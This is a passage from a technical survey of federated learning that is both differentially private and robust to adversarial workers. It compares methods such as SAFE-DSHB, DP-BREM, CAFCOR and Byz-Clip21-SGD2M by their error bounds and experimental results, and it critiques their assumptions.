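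They tested the prediction on a dataset about phishing websites, using logistic regression with 69 parameters, 11 workers and five adversaries. With a batch of 10, the noise alone hampered training. With a batch of 50, training withstood either the noise or the attacks alone, but the two together clearly slowed it and raised the loss. With a batch of 500, training under both reached the same loss and accuracy as a run with neither. A batch of 10 had been enough without noise or attacks, so having both protections took 50 times as many examples per step.

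They conclude that the two protections do not add up for large models, but their evidence does not establish this. Passing their test is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a system that fails it may still train well. The test also relies on a definition of robustness that covers only a single step, which leaves out what the server can learn by comparing a worker's vectors over many rounds. They prove that for strongly convex losses the error after T steps can be of the order of d·ln(1/δ)/(TB²ε²), instead of 1/T without noise. But the example that attains this error uses a hypothetical rule that returns one honest worker's gradient, whereas averaging the gradients of many honest workers would cancel much of the noise.

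Finally, their ε covers one step, so a system that fixes ε for the whole run has to add more noise at each step.

### Three costs that no method avoids

A later analysis replaced the per-step test with the error at the end of training. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, consider n workers with m examples each. Everything an honest worker sends during the run must together satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for each of its examples. They prove that the excess loss on the honest workers' data is then at least of the order of

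d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)·1/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·ζ²

leaving out logarithms, where ζ measures data heterogeneity.

The first term is the error due to privacy alone, without adversaries. The proof takes any distributed method and runs it on n copies of one dataset. This gives a method that estimates that dataset's average, but it uses the data n times, so the privacy guarantee weakens from ε to about ε√n. Known limits on the accuracy of private averages then give a lower bound on the error. The third term is the error due to adversaries alone, without privacy. It arises because, as shown earlier, the server can't tell an adversary from an honest worker with unusual data.

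The second term appears only when a system must be both private and robust to adversarial workers. In the proof, one worker has a private dataset, f other datasets contain only −1, and the rest contain only +1. The method must be accurate whichever n − f workers are honest, so it cannot treat the private dataset as negligible. Its output therefore reveals that dataset's average with a squared error of only about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the method's own error. Privacy limits how precisely the output can reveal this average, so the method's error cannot be too small.

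With a million parameters, 100 workers, ten adversaries, 1,000 examples per worker, ε = 1 and ζ = 1, the terms are 0.01, 0.0000001 and 0.1. The second is smaller than the first whenever there are fewer adversaries than parameters, as is the case for any neural network. Combining the two protections can therefore add negligible error compared with the error from each, if a method reaches the lower bound.

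For 100 workers with 1,000 examples each, the theorem requires ε below about 0.007, far smaller than the ε in this example. Allouah and colleagues say that another proof would remove this condition but give a bound weaker by a logarithmic factor.

### Reaching the lower bound

In SAFE-DSHB, each honest worker clips every example's gradient, averages the results, adds noise and sends its momentum. These steps are familiar, but the robust rule, SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), is new. For every group of n − f vectors, SMEA measures the spread along the direction in which the group spreads most, then returns the average of the group with the smallest such spread.

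This choice of measure limits how much error adversaries can add when workers use privacy noise. The (f, κ)-robustness defined earlier bounds a rule's squared error by κ times the total spread, summed over all directions. Privacy noise spreads vectors in every direction, so with a noise variance of s² per entry, a million parameters and 90 honest workers, the total spread is 1,000,000·s². Along any single direction, the 90 vectors spread by at most about 11,000·s². If κ is 0.1, the bound on squared error is 100,000·s² under the first measure and 1,100·s² under the second. The noise left in the average of the 90 honest vectors is about 11,000·s², so the adversaries add little to it under the second measure, while the bound under the first is about nine times as large as the noise.

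Allouah and colleagues prove that SAFE-DSHB matches the lower bound up to a factor of ln(1/δ) for smooth, strongly convex losses. However, SMEA works only for small systems, because with 100 workers and ten adversaries it must compare about 17 trillion groups in every round. They leave a faster version to future work.

The other obstacle is the assumption that no example's gradient is ever longer than C, whatever the parameters. Clipping then never changes anything, so the proof can ignore clipping bias. Islamov and colleagues object that this assumption fails even for simple quadratic losses. No strongly convex loss can satisfy it everywhere, because its gradient grows without limit away from the minimum. The matching bound therefore makes sense only if the parameters stay in a bounded region, and SAFE-DSHB has no step that keeps them there. The separate guarantee for non-convex losses avoids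 this contradiction but still does not account for the bias.

### Noise from a trusted server

If the workers trust the server, they can send it their vectors without noise. The server can then remove the harmful ones and add noise only to the result. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness reinforce each other in this setting, which fits the earlier finding that differential privacy limits poisoning.

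The server still can't use just any robust rule, because a more sensitive rule needs more noise. *DP-BREM* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2023) illustrates this with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Changing the 5 to 4 moves the average by 0.2 but the median by 1. Adding more numbers makes the average less sensitive, but not necessarily the median. DP-BREM therefore uses centred clipping, which is robust but still takes an average.

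In DP-BREM, each hospital clips each patient's gradient to length at most R, which limits any one patient's influence, and updates its momentum without adding noise. The server takes the difference between each hospital's momentum and the previous noisy aggregate, and clips it to length at most C, which limits any one hospital's influence. It then sums the clipped differences, adds noise once and divides by the number of hospitals.

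One patient can change a hospital's clipped difference by at most R divided by the expected batch size, or by 2C if that is smaller. With R = 1, C = 1 and an average batch of 100, the limit is 0.01, so the noise has to hide a change 200 times smaller than the 2 a whole hospital could cause. A clinic that samples at the same rate but averages five patients per batch has a limit of 0.2. The server adds the same noise for everyone, so the clinic's patients get weaker protection.

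Gu and colleagues compare DP-BREM with a baseline in which every worker adds noise to its gradient before computing momentum. Leaving out the common factors, they bound the average squared gradient length by

- (σ + z√d)·√(1 + f) if the workers add the noise
- σ·√(1 + f + z√d) if the server adds it

With σ = 1, z = 1, 10,000 parameters and ten adversaries, the value is 335 for the baseline and 10.5 for DP-BREM. Without privacy noise, both are 3.3. The gap arises because the effects of noise and adversaries multiply in the baseline, while in DP-BREM they add under the square root.

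Islamov and colleagues point out that the proof behind the comparison treats the honest workers' momenta as independent draws from one distribution. This is unrealistic, since hospitals with different patients don't satisfy the assumption, and the resulting rate contradicts the known lower bound. The true ε may also be higher than the stated one. The privacy calculation relies on sampling to hide records, but momentum, like the stored vectors in error feedback, carries a patient's gradient into later rounds.

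In experiments with ε of 3 or 4, DP-BREM was almost as accurate as ordinary private training when there was no attack, and it generally lost the least accuracy under attack. The baseline with worker noise lost accuracy sharply as the number of adversaries grew. Adding noise to a median gave poor accuracy even without adversaries, as the example with five numbers suggests.

The best radius C depended on the attack. The table shows accuracy in per cent on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with ε = 4. In the "manipulating the Byzantine" attack, adversarial workers send vectors close to the honest ones to avoid detection, whereas in inner-product manipulation they send vectors that deviate strongly from the honest ones.

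| Radius C | No adversaries | 20% adversaries, inner-product manipulation | 20% adversaries, "manipulating the Byzantine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2 | 6.0 | 55.4 |
| 1 | 64.7 | 30.5 | 53.7 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 43.6 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 62.7 | 39.2 | 42.6 |

A server that chose a clipping radius of C = 0.5 to resist the second attack would have almost no defence against the first. The radius hardly matters without an attack, so the server can't find the right one in advance by tuning on clean data.

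Gu and colleagues also designed DP-BREM+, a version for workers who don't trust the server. Each worker clips its own difference and proves cryptographically that the result has length at most C, without revealing it. The workers then generate the noise jointly, so that nobody knows or controls it, and the server learns only the noisy sum. This works because centred clipping needs only a length check and a sum. Each worker's computation grows with the product of n, f and d, so with 100 workers (n), ten adversaries (f) and a million parameters (d), it is on the order of a billion operations per round. Gu and colleagues left the cryptography out of their accuracy experiments because it would not change the results.

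### Noise that cancels between workers

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, avoid most of this cryptography. Their method, CAFCOR, requires only that every pair of workers agree once, before training, on a random seed kept secret from the server.

In each round, the two workers in a pair use their shared seed to generate the same random vector. One adds it to its gradient and the other subtracts it. Suppose three workers train a single number, and the shared values are 4 for workers 1 and 2, −7 for workers 1 and 3, and 2 for workers 2 and 3. Worker 1 adds 4 − 7 = −3 to its gradient, worker 2 adds −4 + 2 = −2, and worker 3 adds 7 − 2 = 5. The noise hides the gradient in each message but cancels when the messages are summed.

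A sum without noise is not private, and adversarial workers can tell the server their secrets. If worker 3 does so, the server can remove all the noise from the messages of workers 1 and 2 except the 4 they share. Adding the two messages cancels the 4 and gives the exact sum of their gradients. Each worker therefore also adds a little independent noise. The variance of this noise can be about n times smaller than local privacy requires, because the shared noise provides most of the protection.

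Two kinds of noise survive in the honest workers' average: their own, and what they share with the f adversaries, who need not cancel it. The error due to privacy is therefore proportional to f + 1. With the whole dataset of a worker as the unit of privacy, and apart from logarithms, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Who adds the noise | Whom the workers trust | Error due to privacy | Relative size for n = 100, f = 5 |
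|---|---|---|---|
| The server | The server | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
| Workers, with shared secrets | Enough other workers to keep their secrets | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 6 |
| Each worker alone | Nobody | d/(nε²) | 100 |

The advantage over local privacy disappears when f grows in proportion to n. It also depends on the robust rule. With a trimmed mean in CAFCOR, the error is of the order of fd/(nε²), which is no better than local privacy with one adversary and worse with more. The reason is the same as for SMEA. Each message still contains about as much noise as under local privacy, and all of that noise affects a rule that depends on the total spread.

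CAFCOR therefore uses its own rule as a practical replacement for SMEA. The server finds the direction in which the vectors spread most and lowers each vector's weight according to its distance from the weighted mean along that direction. It repeats this at most 2f times, until the remaining weight falls below n − 2f, and returns the weighted mean from the pass with the smallest spread. Each pass removes at least one vector completely, so the work grows roughly with f·n·d instead of with the number of possible groups. The server needs to know an upper bound on f but not how noisy the honest vectors are.

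Allouah and colleagues trained a network with 431,080 parameters for 30 rounds with 100 workers under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. With five adversaries who kept their secrets from the server, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as private training with a trusted server and no adversaries. When the adversaries shared their secrets, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points on MNIST and hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. Under local privacy, accuracy was roughly 30% at most, even without adversaries.

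These experiments show that the cancellation works, but the privacy is very weak. With five adversaries, ε for a worker's whole dataset was 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. At ε = 27.8, changing that dataset could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about a trillion. The honest workers also had similar data, which makes an adversary easier to recognise. The convergence theorem uses the same bounded-gradient assumption as SAFE-DSHB.

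A separate test of the new robust rule used central privacy, ten honest workers with different data and ε = 13.7 per example. Under label-flipping, the new rule reached about 90% accuracy, nearly the same as training without adversaries, while the best of the trimmed mean and the two medians reached just over 50%. Under sign-flipping, the new rule reached almost 80%.

### Without a server

Workers who train without a server have to add noise themselves, and no single party sees all the vectors. *ImprovDML* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes both the robust rule and the definition of privacy for this setting. Each worker adds Gaussian noise to its gradient, takes a step and sends the new model to its neighbours. It then combines the models it receives into a point guaranteed to lie in the convex hull of its honest neighbours' models (a weighted average of them with non-negative weights).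 Clipped exchange and similar rules only approximate such an average, and the errors push the honest models apart.

The guarantee requires fewer than N/(d + 1) of a worker's N neighbours to be adversarial, where d is the number of model parameters. Tolerating one adversary therefore requires at least four neighbours with two parameters, 71 with the 69 parameters of the phishing model, and more than a million with a million parameters. For neural networks of ordinary size, Liu and colleagues' convergence theorem thus holds only if no worker has an adversarial neighbour. The computation also becomes harder as d grows.

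To avoid clipping, they use concentrated geo-privacy, a definition in which the allowed difference between two results grows with the squared distance between the two inputs. If replacing a record moves the input ten times as far, the allowed difference is 100 times as large. They report a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than differential privacy gives, but the two guarantees are not equivalent, and patients with unusual values get the least protection even though they are the easiest to recognise.

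The definition also lets Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that gradients have limited length. They assume instead that a gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in the data. The hospital model violates this assumption. Its gradient is the error multiplied by the measurements, so changing the outcome by 1 changes the gradient more when the measurements are larger.

### Robust aggregation with error feedback

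Islamov and colleagues removed the bounded-gradient assumption without changing the definition of privacy. Their Byz-Clip21-SGD2M adds a robust rule to Clip21-SGD2M, the method with error feedback and two kinds of momentum. Worker i keeps a running average uᵢ of its gradients and an estimate vᵢ, and the server keeps its own copy mᵢ of each worker's estimate. One round has these steps:

1. The server moves the model against the current aggregate v and sends out the new parameters.
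2. Each honest worker computes a gradient on a sample and updates uᵢ ← (1 − β)uᵢ + β · (new gradient).
3. It sends clip(uᵢ − vᵢ) plus fresh Gaussian noise.
4. It updates vᵢ ← vᵢ + b · clip(uᵢ − vᵢ), without the noise.
5. Adversarial workers send whatever they like.
6. For every worker, the server updates mᵢ ← mᵢ + b · (message from worker i).
7. The server applies a robust rule to m₁, …, mₙ to get the new v.

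Suppose uᵢ = (3, 4), vᵢ and mᵢ are zero, C = 1 and b = 0.1. The difference has length 5, so clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). If the noise is (0.5, −0.3), the worker sends (1.1, 0.5). Its own estimate becomes (0.06, 0.08) and the server's copy becomes (0.11, 0.05). The two differ by b times the noise.

The robust rule needs a separate mᵢ for each worker, because a single running sum would mix adversarial messages with honest ones. For 10,000 workers and a million parameters, these copies take about 40 gigabytes. Alternatively, each worker can compute its own mᵢ and send it.

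Clipping in step 3 protects the workers' data, but it does not protect the server from adversarial workers, because they can skip it. All protection against them comes from the aggregation rule in step 7, which can be any (f, κ)-robust rule with κ proportional to f/n.

The proof makes the same assumptions about the losses and the sampling noise as the one for Clip21-SGD2M. It needs a measure of heterogeneity only at the starting point, not along the whole run. With H honest workers, and apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the average squared gradient length is a starting value multiplied by R + R^(2/3), where

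R = √d/(√H·ε) + √(f/n)·√d/ε + √(f/n)

As in the trilemma, the three terms are the error due to privacy, to the interaction between privacy and adversaries, and to adversaries. With d = 10⁶, H = 10⁴ and ε = 0.5, the first term alone is 1,000/(100 × 0.5) = 20, and at the same d and ε it falls below 1 only with more than four million honest workers. As with Clip21-SGD2M, the bound is therefore looser than the one that holds before any training. It shows how the error scales but doesn't predict accuracy.

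If 10% of the workers are adversarial, the second term is 632. It is about √f times the first, so it dominates once there are more than a few adversaries. Islamov and colleagues cite the similar form of the trilemma's lower bound as evidence that their analysis is essentially tight, but the interaction term in the lower bound does not contain d. The extra factor in their bound comes from allowing any robust rule that controls the total spread, and SMEA and CAFCOR's rule avoid it.

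R also doesn't depend on the amount of data per worker. In the trilemma, the error added by privacy falls as 1/m², because one example among m changes an average only slightly. Here the worker clips the whole difference, so one example could in principle change a message by up to 2C, however many others there are. Sampling also doesn't strengthen the guarantee, for the same reason as with Clip21-SGD2M. Islamov and colleagues list sampling among the open problems.

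They tested the method on MNIST with 20 honest workers, a varying number of adversaries and values of ε from 3 to 23, although the theorem assumes ε below 1. The adversaries either sent the honest average multiplied by −10 or trained on wrong labels. In every setting, the method's average result over three runs matched or beat those of SAFE-DSHB and plain clipping with a robust rule. They tried several step sizes and thresholds for every method, and the stated ε does not include the privacy lost in those trials.

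The stated ε values also look too small because of how the experiments set the noise, whose standard deviation is (C/ε)·√(T·ln(1/δ)). Two clipped differences can be 2C apart. With that sensitivity and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise for a nominal ε of 3 guarantees only an ε of about 8.6 over the whole run, and the noise for a nominal ε of 23 guarantees only an ε well over 100. The comparison between methods is still informative, but it provides little evidence about accuracy under strong privacy.

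### Whether robust training needs clipping when nobody adds noise

Without privacy noise, Islamov and colleagues set the threshold to infinity and call clipping "no longer needed". This seems to contradict the results for ARC, the adaptive rule from the previous sections, in which clipping was crucial in practice.

Part of the disagreement is only about words, because "clipping" refers to two different operations. Islamov and colleagues remove the clipping that each worker applies to its own difference. This clipping is meant to limit sensitivity, and without noise it only slows the estimates down. ARC clips at the server, where adversaries can't avoid it.

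The rest comes from the theory's worst-case bound and its assumption about heterogeneity. Islamov and colleagues prove that, without clipping, the average squared gradient length falls to the order of (f/n)ζ², which matches the known lower bound. No clipping rule can improve on that order for every possible loss, so a worst-case analysis gives no reason to include one. The bound also assumes that heterogeneity is at most ζ everywhere, which rules out a feedback effect that arises if honest gradients differ more as they grow, because attacks that enlarge them then also make adversaries harder to recognise.

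In practice, training usually starts from well-chosen parameters, where honest gradients have moderate length. ARC keeps the aggregate no longer than the longest honest vector, so adversaries can't quickly drive the model out of this favourable region. The worst case includes starting points with no such region to protect. In experiments, ARC's benefit shrank as the starting parameters grew beyond their usual size, which is consistent with this explanation.

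Islamov and colleagues' theorem holds for any rule that satisfies their definition of robustness, and adding ARC to such a rule keeps it robust with a somewhat larger κ. A server could therefore apply ARC before the robust rule in step 7, with or without privacy noise, and keep the guarantee up to a constant factor.
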